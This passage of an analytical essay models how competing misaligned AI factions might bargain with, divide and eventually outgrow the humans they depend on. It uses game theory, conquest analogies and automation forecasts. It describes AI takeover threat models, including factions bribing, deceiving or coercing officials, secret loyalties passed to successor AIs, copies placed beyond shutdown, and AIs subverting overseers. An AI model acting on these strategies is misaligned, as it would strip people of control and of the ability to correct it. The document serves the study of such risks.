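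After the 5-unit payment, A holds exactly half of the total and would pass that mark if it grew even slightly faster than the others. For a human ally, unequal growth makes any balance temporary unless the parties keep redividing what they have. Niou and Ordeshook took up this problem in separate work on preventive war.

### Halting AI before the terms get worse

Humans who expect to lose their position can refuse to let AI become strong enough to take it. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans halt AI development after the first bargain, and so keep its terms permanently, if a second bargain with a stronger AI would give them less. If they would halt in one case, they would also halt in an otherwise identical case where the AI is more independent, has more bargaining power, or could hurt them more if bargaining broke down.

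The halt can be very wasteful. In Mohseni's computed example, for an AI with no concern for humans, the first bargain gives humans about 62 percent of the resources and a welfare of 134, where 100 is the pre-AI baseline. The AI produces about 0.76 units of what it wants. In the second period, the AI is fifty times as capable and humans also use resources more productively, so 19 percent of the resources would be enough to keep human welfare at 134. The AI could use the rest to produce about 81 units.

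Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself to leave humans slightly more than that 19 percent. If it cannot, a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer humans a welfare of about 20, which is what they would get if bargaining failed. Humans therefore halt, and the AI loses about 80 units. Across the levels of independence and bargaining power that Mohseni tried for the second period, humans halted wastefully in 65 percent of cases.

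A moderately caring AI makes this worse. With an alignment weight of 0.8 out of 1, wasteful halts occur in 86 percent of cases, because the AI's concern gives humans a better first bargain and so more to lose. The halts disappear only when the weight passes about 0.995. These figures depend on the numbers Mohseni chose for the example, but they suggest that an AI with some concern for humans still needs a way to make promises.

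When two factions compete, a swing ally acting alone comes closest to halting the contest by backing neither. This preserves the current division of power only as long as the factions don't grow too strong for the ally's support to matter.

### What could bind an AI

If A rewards its human allies in advance, they don't have to trust it to do so later, but A could take some rewards back after winning. It could seize data centers it had handed over, whereas people would keep a disease cure that A had already published. Rewards that make humans stronger would do more to deter a betrayal, but they also leave A with fewer resources to fight B.

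Fearon (1996) examines payments of this kind in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and whoever holds more of it is more likely to win a war. As long as small transfers change the odds only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger state takes a little at a time, and the weaker one gives in because losing each slice is better for it than going to war. If extra territory improves the odds only modestly, the transfers end in a stable and roughly equal division, but if it improves them sharply, the larger state gradually eliminates the smaller one or comes close.

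The second case corresponds to a high *m*, meaning a decisive contest. In such a contest, a small ally can be worth most before victory, but the winner could also wear that ally down most easily afterward. Fearon finds that war can still break out if a single concession, such as a state giving up a mountain pass, would change the odds abruptly. For humans, giving up the last chip factory or the controls of the power grid might be such a concession.

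Shared control would require that the winner be unable to overpower its partner. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people may want to give up their guns so that others will accept them into a coalition. In the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest person would have to give up more than half of their power. With 4.5 left, they would form the smallest stable majority with 3 and 4, and the three would eliminate the person with 5. After defeating B, A would have to go further, because a partnership of two is stable only if both have equal power. If A had 45 units and humans had 15, A would have to transfer 15 to them, leaving each with 30. If A had 450 units to humans' 15, it would have to transfer more than 217.

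A faction might instead give humans a veto over its weapons or build the promise into its own software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers giving AI agents ways to bind themselves, but warns that others may believe such a commitment only if no human can change it. To make an AI's promise credible, humans could then have to give up the power to retrain it. Rivals might also race to make incompatible commitments, which could cause a conflict. Mohseni adds that any such commitment must hold even if the AI later becomes able to outthink whoever enforces it. The terms would reflect each side's bargaining power when they were set, so humans would do better to negotiate early.

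A promise can be useful even if it might not be kept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this is hard if they are confident that the United States will gain the advantage and use it against them. If they have doubts, reassurance only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war. Similarly, humans who have a 15 percent share in a stable standoff should accept A's promise of 25 percent if they see more than a 60 percent chance that A will win and keep its word. If the standoff is about to collapse anyway, a much lower chance is enough.

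The remaining safeguard is to keep the losing side alive. Humans could help A until B was weaker and then stop, so that B and the humans could still ally against A. If the fighting destroys B's machines, B must keep more than 30 of its 40 units, because B and the humans together need more than A's 45. If A captures the machines, humans must stop it before it takes 5 units, because each captured unit strengthens A as well as weakening B. Humans would have to judge that moment during a war, using information partly supplied by A, and then all change sides together.

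## Human groups that back different AI factions

If AI faction A has a strength of 45, faction B has 40 and humans have 15, humans can choose the winner, but only if enough of them back the same side. If people with 8 units of strength help A and people with 7 help B, A wins by 53 to 47. Their efforts cancel out except for one unit. A was already 5 units ahead, so it would have won without them.

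The table shows other ways to divide the 15 units. The last column gives A's chance of winning a decisive contest, with *m* = 10.

| Units that help A | Units that help B | Units that stay out | Strength of A against B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 45 to 40 | 76% |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 53 to 47 | 77% |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 60 to 40 | 98% |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 45 to 55 | 12% |
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 45 to 48 | 34% |
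| 0 | 7 | 8 | 45 to 47 | 39% |

If everyone takes a side, B becomes the stronger faction only if it gets more than 10 of the 15 units. But in each of the last two rows, one human group stays out and the other is enough to put B ahead. Two groups that distrust each other could therefore keep most of their leverage without fighting on the same side, if each promised not to help the faction that the other opposed.

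The split also changes the bargaining, because A now needs only one of the two groups to be sure of a majority, while B needs both. On the Shapley–Shubik index, each human group has 1/6, so together they still have the 1/3 that humans had when united. But A's index rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and B's falls to 1/6. A can now play the human groups off against each other, as people had hoped to do with the AIs, by asking both what they want and dealing with the one that asks for less.

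### Suppliers who undercut one another

Mohseni's Proposition 8 describes how far competition can reduce what human groups get from an AI. Several identical groups can each supply an input that the AI needs. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI makes a deal with whichever asks for least. The others get their disagreement point, which is the payoff they would have without a deal.

Suppose every group's disagreement point, which is what it would have without a sale, is 50 on the scale where the pre-AI baseline is 100. If one group is about to sell for 80, another can ask for 79 and make the sale instead, which is much better than 50. The first can then ask for 78, and so on. The bidding stops at 50 because no group gains by selling for less, so even the group that makes the sale ends up at 50. If the disagreement points differ, say 30, 45 and 60, the group at 30 makes the sale and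 gets at most 45.

How much the AI needs the input doesn't affect the price. An AI that would lose 99 percent of its output without the input still pays only 50, because it doesn't depend on any particular seller. Mohseni concludes that an AI's dependence protects people only if nobody can undercut them, for example because the suppliers control the input jointly.

The result assumes that each group can supply everything the AI wants. If the AI needed the output of all the groups together, each could hold out for more. A second AI faction can also strengthen the groups' bargaining position. Two factions that each need a separate supplier will compete for two human groups, but if there are three groups, one is left without a buyer and has a reason to accept less.

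An agreement among suppliers to hold out also depends on trust. Suppose two groups each get 30 if both hold out, a group that makes a separate deal gets 20, and a group that holds out alone gets nothing. Holding out is then worthwhile only if a group thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A faction could weaken the agreement by making each group doubt the other, which would take fewer resources than raising its offer.

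### A small group at the chokepoint

Some people may escape this competition because they control an input nobody else can sell. Mohseni computes an example in which an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. The AI has half the bargaining power, the elite has 35 percent and everyone else shares 15 percent. If bargaining fails, the elite loses a fifth of its old standard of living, while the rest lose four-fifths.

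Even if the AI gives no weight to people's welfare, the elite 5 percent stay above the pre-AI baseline until the AI's independence (θ) passes 0.92. The other 95 percent fall below it at a much lower θ. They stay above it at a θ of 0.5 only if the AI's alignment weight is at least 0.81 out of 1, and at a θ of 0.9 only if the weight is at least 0.96. The population average can be above the baseline while most people are below it.

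The gap comes from the values Mohseni chose for bargaining power and losses. If everyone else had the elite's bargaining power and lost as little in a breakdown, they would need no concern from the AI at θ = 0.5. Proposition 8 gives one reason to expect the difference in bargaining power, which is that an AI can replace one ordinary worker with another. Whether the majority does well then depends on how the elite treats it.

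The British minister Liz Kendall said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech on technology and security, that five companies control 70 percent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. If the five acted together, they would resemble Mohseni's elite. Because they compete, they are more like the suppliers in Proposition 8, though a faction that wanted most of the world's AI compute would still have to deal with several of them.

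### Leaving the judging to others

Humans can also get AI systems to help them by rewarding the ones that do, but somebody has to find out which ones those are. Suppose a hundred cloud companies can each screen AI customers at a cost of 5, and each company's screening is worth 1 to every company, including itself. If they all screen, each gains 95. But a company that stops screening saves 5 and loses only 1, so every company is tempted to stop, and if they all stop, none of them gains anything. Economists call a benefit like this, which people can enjoy without paying for it, a *public good*.

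Lo and Zhao add this problem to their model of lineages, in which AI systems help people because people restore helpful systems first after a failure. In the extended version, some people spend resources checking which systems have helped, and the rest choose at random. As before, failures strike in 2 percent of cycles and helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent. If the checkers never make mistakes, the formula gives these results.

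| People who check | AI systems that help |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 71% or fewer | None |

If the checkers are right only 95 percent of the time, at least 79 percent of people must take part before an AI lineage gains anything by helping, so even a large majority can do the work properly and get nothing for it.

Lo and Zhao then ask whether the checkers would keep checking. When everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI equally, checkers always do worse than non-checkers, and checking dies out. It can survive if checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people are already checking, because otherwise there are no helpful systems to benefit from. The number required falls as AI comes to matter more to human welfare. If that happens too slowly, checking disappears before checkers would start to do better than non-checkers.

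In the model, checking spreads or declines over generations, as people who check have more or fewer descendants than people who don't. People can switch to an easier habit much faster by copying others. The model also leaves out institutions. A government can tax everyone to pay for AI inspectors, as it does for food inspectors. But governments can still free-ride on each other, because a country benefits from inspections that other countries pay for.

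### Where people would probably divide

The United States and China are the most obvious candidates to back opposite sides. If faction A ran mostly on American models and faction B on Chinese ones, each government might see its local faction as a national asset, as in *AI 2027*. Relations in 2026 give little reason to expect a common front. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July policy dialogue, concludes that the two countries are moving further apart. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work, and Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

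American allies may not follow Washington either. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act after the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable. A country that has lost access to one supplier's AI has a reason to look for another supplier, and a faction could offer itself as the replacement.

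Competing companies could also back different factions. A faction's members would probably be copies of models from one developer or a few, which earn their income from those models. Shutting down faction A might ruin its developer and send that developer's customers to the company behind faction B. Each company would then have a commercial reason to believe that the other's models were the dangerous ones. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 applied only to its own work, so competitors could continue theirs.

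A smaller group might side with AI on principle. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Neither was recommending an alliance with a misaligned faction, and someone who admires AI might dislike both factions. But a faction that needed only a few thousand human helpers could find them in a tiny minority of people. These views may also be more common among AI researchers, some of whom have day-to-day control of the computers AI runs on.

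Personal attachment could divide people into smaller groups, because different people are attached to different systems. Users who campaigned for GPT-4o, for example, were defending it against its own successor. If two factions each had devoted users, neither group would accept the other's AI as a reasonable substitute, and each faction could use its skill at persuasion to keep its users loyal.

### Conquerors with local allies

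Small groups of outsiders have exploited divisions of this kind before. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. In 1521 he made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an Inca civil war, and took the capital in alliance with some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, captured key ports around the Indian Ocean with the help of local allies.

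Kokotajlo infers from conquests like those of Cortés and Pizarro that a small AI with a modest advantage in technology and strategy might also be able to take over. The conquerors were divided, as the locals were. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Even so, the outsiders recruited the locals against each other, and not the other way around. Kokotajlo attributes this partly to the outsiders' diplomatic experience and partly to causes he leaves open. He expects AIs could likewise compete fiercely with one another and still conquer the world.

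Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and historians describe the conquest differently. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Restall argues that native allies so outnumbered the Spaniards that the conquest was in many respects a civil war. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of the army at Tenochtitlan. The victory is therefore better evidence about who ends up in charge of a large alliance than about what a small force can do alone.

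The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Carballo rejects the later charge that they were traitors to their people, because they were acting for Tlaxcala against its Aztec enemies.

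The Tlaxcalans also misunderstood what they were joining. In central Mexico, a dominant city usually taxed the cities it defeated and left them to run their own politics and religion. The Tlaxcalans had reason to expect the same from Spain, but Spain wanted direct control. Human groups that bargained with an AI faction could make the same mistake, since they would know even less about its goals than the Tlaxcalans knew about Spain's.

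Sources disagree about how the Spaniards treated their allies afterward. Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke treaties with them. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the allies received substantial long-term benefits. Carballo's account falls between the two. Tlaxcala was recognized as a partly self-governing "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, while its soldiers kept helping Spain in wars from Central America to the present-day southwestern United States. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* notes that the Tlaxcalans defended their privileges over the following centuries by reminding the crown of their service. Tlaxcala still had something to offer after Tenochtitlan fell because Spain still needed soldiers, whereas a victorious AI faction might have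 no further wars to fight.

The LessWrong essay suggests that an AI faction might keep its promises to humans for the sake of its reputation. Division among humans could strengthen this motive. A faction that had won over one human group and wanted three more would have a reason to treat the first group well while the others watched. That reason would disappear once the last group joined. The essay also warns that a faction might want a reputation for cruelty toward those who resisted, and that a weak faction would have more use for terror than one that could win easily.

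### How division can protect people

Human unity is also risky, because a single authority that could deliver all 15 units would be a single target. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor and used him for months to give orders to the empire. Cortés had earlier ruled Tenochtitlan through its captive emperor. An AI faction might not need to capture anyone, since it could bribe, deceive or advise the people in charge. Forethought warns that AI systems with secret loyalties could pass them on to later generations of AI, until systems with those loyalties were running in powerful institutions such as the military. Testing might not detect the loyalties.

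Whether division helps depends on what humans are trying to do. Suppose the wrong faction has a 20 percent chance of capturing a united authority, so the right faction wins 80 percent of the time. Now suppose humans are divided into five independent blocs, each with 3 units and the same 20 percent chance of capture.

| Side that humans want to win | One authority | Five independent blocs |
|---|---|---|
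| A, which starts with 45 | 80% | 99% |
| B, which starts with 40 | 80% | 74% |

A wins with human help unless B captures more than 10 of the 15 units. That would take at least four of the five blocs, which is very unlikely. Division among humans therefore protects people who want to preserve an existing lead and slightly hurts those who want to overturn one.

The calculation assumes the blocs are independent, and they may not be. If five governments took advice from copies of one model, a faction that controlled the model could capture all five at once. The blocs must also agree about which faction should win, or they will cancel each other out as in the first example.

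A united authority could also betray the people it represented without any pressure from an AI. Like Mohseni's elite, the officials who controlled the world's chips could accept terms that left them comfortable and everyone else below the baseline. Rival governments would at least have a reason to expose such a deal.

### What coordination exists

The most ambitious current proposal comes from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The resulting agreement, the Manchester Compact, would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI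 at Center* (2026).

Burnham gave a parliamentary committee a reason for the timing by reading from a letter by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, that this appears to be speeding up development, and that nobody knows how far it will go.

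The G20 already has a text on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated September 2 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. It has a different emphasis, opening with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, thinks Britain can lead on safeguards against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

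If governments adopted the Compact, it could help with some of the problems above. Incident reports might be the first sign that a faction existed. Independent checks would spread the work of judging AI systems, which people would otherwise leave to one another. But the elements announced so far would not oblige any country to deny a faction chips or labor, so two signatories could still back opposite sides.

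The G20's membership is another difficulty, because a joint refusal to supply chips would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, does not belong to the G20. The Netherlands, home of the lithography supplier ASML, takes part as a member only through the European Union.

The two largest powers could keep the 15 units from canceling out without joining the same side if each promised not to help a faction that the other was fighting. The Shenzhen agreement contains no such promise. It concerns who makes military decisions and does not limit which AI systems either country may help.

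## The order and speed in which the leverage is lost

Agreement among governments would protect human leverage only while the AI factions still needed something that people control. That need will probably end at different times for research, factories and weapons. Ajeya Cotra has proposed measuring how far it has shrunk in any part of the economy by asking how much output would fall if everyone working there disappeared.

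### Three thresholds

In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that farmers who gave up their tractors and harvesters would probably lose well over 90 percent of their output. But if people could do no farm work at all, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero. Cotra says that this has always been true of every major sector.

She defines three thresholds that a sector could pass as AI improves:

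- *Adequacy*: output falls by less than 100 percent when the people leave, because the machines can make some progress alone.
- *Parity*: removing the people would cost less output than removing the AIs.
- *Supremacy*: output rises when the people leave, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

AI is well past supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program only by playing every move their own program recommends.

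People could still have most of their leverage at parity. Suppose a sector produces 100 units with both people and AIs, 10 without the AIs and 15 without the people. It has passed parity, yet the AIs would lose 85 percent of the output if people refused to work. Their independence (θ) is 0.15. In Mohseni's model, an AI with no concern for human welfare would still give up as much as 85 percent of the resources to keep people working. Cotra's test for the "full automation" of AI research is stricter than parity. Progress must slow by less than 25 percent when a leading company loses all its technical staff. That corresponds to a θ above 0.75, so the most the AI would give up is less than 25 percent of the resources. At supremacy, it would give up nothing.

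Each threshold applies to one sector, but a faction's independence depends on all the sectors it needs. A faction that could do its own research but could not repair a power station might manage without people for a few months and then fail within a few years.

### When AI might pass them

Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production. AI production includes the chips, the factories and machines that make them, the power plants, and everything else that goes into building and running AI.

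She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years. She would not be very surprised if it already had, but her best guess is that if AI agents replaced all the researchers today, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. It would be hard to tell when the threshold had passed, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. Parity might take another couple of years. Millions of AI researchers would then be at work instead of thousands of people, and she thinks supremacy could follow within a year. Counting from 2026, her dates are roughly 2028 for adequacy, 2030 for parity and 2031 for supremacy.

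Other forecasts for research fall in the same period. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) put his median for an "Automated Coder", a milestone close to parity in programming, at mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives just under a 30 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15 percent.

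Production would come later. Cotra expects the AIs that emerge from automated research to learn physical skills, such as mining and electrical engineering, from far less data than today's systems need. Passing the thresholds in production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. Her forecast for self-sufficient AI is the best guide to her dates, because such AI would need at least adequacy in production. In an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that it might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten, by early 2036. In her forecasts for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she gave it a 2.5 percent chance of arriving that year. Supremacy in production would come much later. People would then be worse than useless at any physical goal with a measurable outcome, including blowing something up, and every country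 would depend on automated armed forces.

### What the companies' own figures show

Reports from late 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI research still needs people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the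 computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a November estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

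OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's agents as uneven in ability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI concluded that people were "still central to AI development".

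These findings are compatible because they measure different things. A speed-up shows what a company would lose without its AIs, while Cotra's thresholds also depend on what it would lose without its people. If AI doubles the pace of research, removing the AIs would halve it. The sector then reaches parity only if the AIs alone could sustain more than half the doubled pace, and nothing in these reports suggests that they could. Google's 88 percent is closer to what the thresholds require, but it counts a change that needed one sentence of guidance the same as one that a person half wrote.

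Parity becomes easier to reach as the speed-up grows. With a tenfold speed-up, AIs working alone would need to sustain only a little more than a tenth of the pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles about every five months. On that trend, a twofold speed-up would become seventeenfold in 20 months, and AIs working alone would need to sustain only about 6 percent of the pace to reach parity. The estimate relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees said AI's boost to their coding had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The update acknowledges that they probably overestimate the boost.

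### Ten years or fifty

In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra gives better than even odds that it will arrive within ten years. Lee's median is about fifty years, with less than a 10 percent chance in the next twenty and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee reasons mostly from earlier robots. In about 2020 he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches at a university, and wrote that such machines seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repair costs and thin profit margins. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a prototype that matches the human body to hundreds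 of millions of affordable robots, and he doesn't think the prototype is close. Engineers can build an airplane but not a bird that lands on a branch, and some human abilities, such as healing a cut finger, may also be impossible to reproduce in steel and plastic.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software work in parallel, with general improvements in AI helping both. She points out that engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, because developers had trained models on a very broad range of text. She thinks general-purpose robots will take over many kinds of physical work in the same way. Once such robots exist, she doubts that regulation or habit would keep AI companies and their suppliers from using them for more than a couple of years. She also thinks highly capable AI might skip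 robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

The number of robots may not hold back the replacement of human workers for long. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* uses comparable industries to estimate that output of mature types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months, but leaves open whether the comparison is too optimistic. If makers ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and output doubles at that pace, they would be shipping 30 million a year in eight to twelve years. That is about the number of workers that Cotra and Lee think AI depends on now. Parts suppliers would have to expand too, because the supply of high-precision gear units currently limits output to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

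Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. This year's shipments are already more than double last year's installations, so the evidence has moved somewhat toward Cotra's view. But Lee would also want to see robots become cheap and easy to repair. Robot software is also improving. Google DeepMind released a new robotics model on November 11 (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*).

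### What would replace each asset

An asset's value to a faction can fade gradually or collapse all at once. It fades if the faction can replace the asset piece by piece, as when it adds solar panels and buys a little less electricity each year. If a partial replacement is useless, the asset keeps its value until the replacement is finished. A chip factory that is 90 percent complete makes no chips, so a faction building one needs TSMC until the factory opens.

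| What humans hold | What could replace it | Position in late 2026 | How its value would decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt or retrain AI | Copies on machines the operator does not control | Operators can halt closed models within seconds but cannot recall open ones | Holds, then collapses, perhaps in a day |
| Research help | AI researchers | People still steer most work at the leading companies | Holds while AI cannot do some essential task, then falls quickly |
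| Work and obedience of officials | The faction's own models, with surveillance and drones for enforcement | AI advises and drafts, while people sign and enforce | Fades office by office |
| Legal recognition | Front companies, and later agreements that factions enforce themselves | AI systems cannot own property or sue | Fades as factions buy less from people |
| Physical labor | Robots | Few humanoid robots work in factories or warehouses | Pay falls early, while the number of workers needed shrinks over years |
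| Power stations | The faction's own generators and panels | Some AI data centers already generate their own power | Fades at a different speed in each place |
| Chip factories | A new or captured factory | A new factory takes TSMC two to three years to build | Holds, then collapses |
| Weapons | Automated weapons, or copies out of reach | Governments hold nearly all heavy weapons | Holds, then collapses |

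Research is one of the assets that keep their value for a while and then lose it suddenly, even though AI is taking over its tasks one by one. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks a model completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. If even one of the tasks it never completes is essential, research can't continue without people, however much of the other work AI does. The people who can do that task would become fewer and more important. They could more easily agree to refuse together, but a faction would also have fewer people to bribe.

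### A likely order

The first power humans would lose is probably the power to halt or retrain a faction. A faction could not fight a war while its operator could still switch it off, so by the time two factions were openly competing, each would probably have copies that nobody could shut down. This loss is also the hardest to predict, since a single theft of a faction's weights could cause it.

Help with research and other work on computers would probably go next, followed by the obedience of officials and the value of legal recognition, as the factions came to rely less on offices, banks and courts. Physical labor would last longer because robots take time to build, and chip factories would probably last longest. Wiblin notes that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing only about 20 percent a year, even during an AI boom. At that rate it doubles in a little under four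 years. A faction could not speed up that growth much by thinking faster, at least until it had redesigned the machines.

Weapons are harder to place in this order. Cotra's account of supremacy in production implies that human armies would be useless by the time AIs reach that stage, but they could lose their value much earlier if a faction had spread its copies beyond the armies' reach.

These losses would be linked, because AI that could do its own research would also get better at replacing the other things people provide. Cotra's dates leave about five years between AI supremacy in research and a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI. During those years people might still own every chip factory, while the factions expected to need people for less and less time.

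### The case for a different order

A faction might seize factories and weapons before it could replace any researchers. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. If they could manipulate or coerce the people who already run the machines, they would not need to invent better robots first. The owners of chip factories and power stations would then lose their leverage early, and workers would keep theirs longest, though they might be working under guard.

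This is the best argument against the order above, but it is stronger for weapons than for chip factories. A faction might gain control of an automated arsenal through a software flaw or a few bribed officials, but a captured chip factory is of little use without its engineers. Capture could therefore move weapons from near the end of the order to near the beginning, while leaving the factories near the end.

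Humans could also keep leverage in research for longer than in physical labor. Wiblin points out that programming is a shrinking part of what AI company staff do, and that long, messy tasks might be automated many years after it. If Lee's cheap, specialized machines took over most factory work first, a few hundred researchers might become the hardest people to replace. METR's finding that nothing is yet holding back faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against this, though a bottleneck might become visible only after AI had done the easier work.

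### Why leverage falls before an asset is replaced

A faction that can replace a single asset pays only to avoid the delay, and the same is true of human help as a whole. Suppose a faction will be able to do without humans completely in *T* years. Let *r* be the rate at which it discounts the future and λ the rate at which it risks losing everything to its rival while it waits. If the faction achieves nothing in the meantime, the delay costs it

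1 − e^(−(*r* + λ)*T*)

of the prize, and it would never pay humans more than that. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent a year. In the last column, the faction also faces a 30 percent yearly rate of losing to its rival. Because the rates compound continuously, this amounts to about a 26 percent chance of defeat over one year.

| Years until the faction can do without humans | Most it would pay without a rival | Most it would pay with a rival |
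|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 5 | 39% | 86% |
| 3 | 26% | 70% |
| 1 | 10% | 33% |
| ¼ | 2% | 10% |

A year before a replacement is ready, a faction without a rival would give up at most 10 percent for something it still could not do without. News can lower that maximum, just as time does. If a research advance convinced the faction that it would need people for three more years instead of ten, the maximum would drop from 63 to 26 percent before anyone had built a new robot.

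How much a faction would offer depends on its own forecast of how long it will need people. At the same discount rate, a faction that had no rival and expected to need people for fifty years, as Lee does, would give up as much as 99 percent of the prize to avoid the wait. One that shared Cotra's view would give up at most about 63 percent. A very patient faction would offer much less than either, because at a discount rate of 1 percent, a five-year wait reduces the value of the prize by only 5 percent.

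Rivalry keeps human leverage higher, as the last column shows, but it also makes the decline more sudden. As the wait shrinks from ten years to five, the limit falls by 24 points without a rival and by only 12 with one. With a rival, it then falls by another 53 points in the next four years. Humans watching what the factions were willing to give would see little change until late. If the contest ended with five years left, in victory or settlement, the limit would drop from 86 to 39 percent at once.

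Humans benefit from rivalry only if they refuse just one faction, because two factions that are both refused can wait more safely. A faction that can work partly without people also loses less by waiting. If it could keep half its output during a five-year wait and had no rival, it would lose about 20 percent of the prize instead of 39 percent.

A faction can also shorten the wait by spending on robots and factories. Suppose that spending a tenth of the prize this way would cut the wait from five years to three. By refusing human help, a faction without a rival would then lose about 33 percent of the prize, and a faction with one about 73 percent, including what it spent on the robots. Humans could ask for at most those shares, down from 39 and 86 percent. Asking for more would give the faction a reason to replace them sooner.

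### What could slow the loss

Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. Cotra wants a detailed map of AI production showing how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, and how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". Researchers could then track that number over time. For AI research, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that include how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to computing and other capital instead of staff, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often they subvert their overseers.

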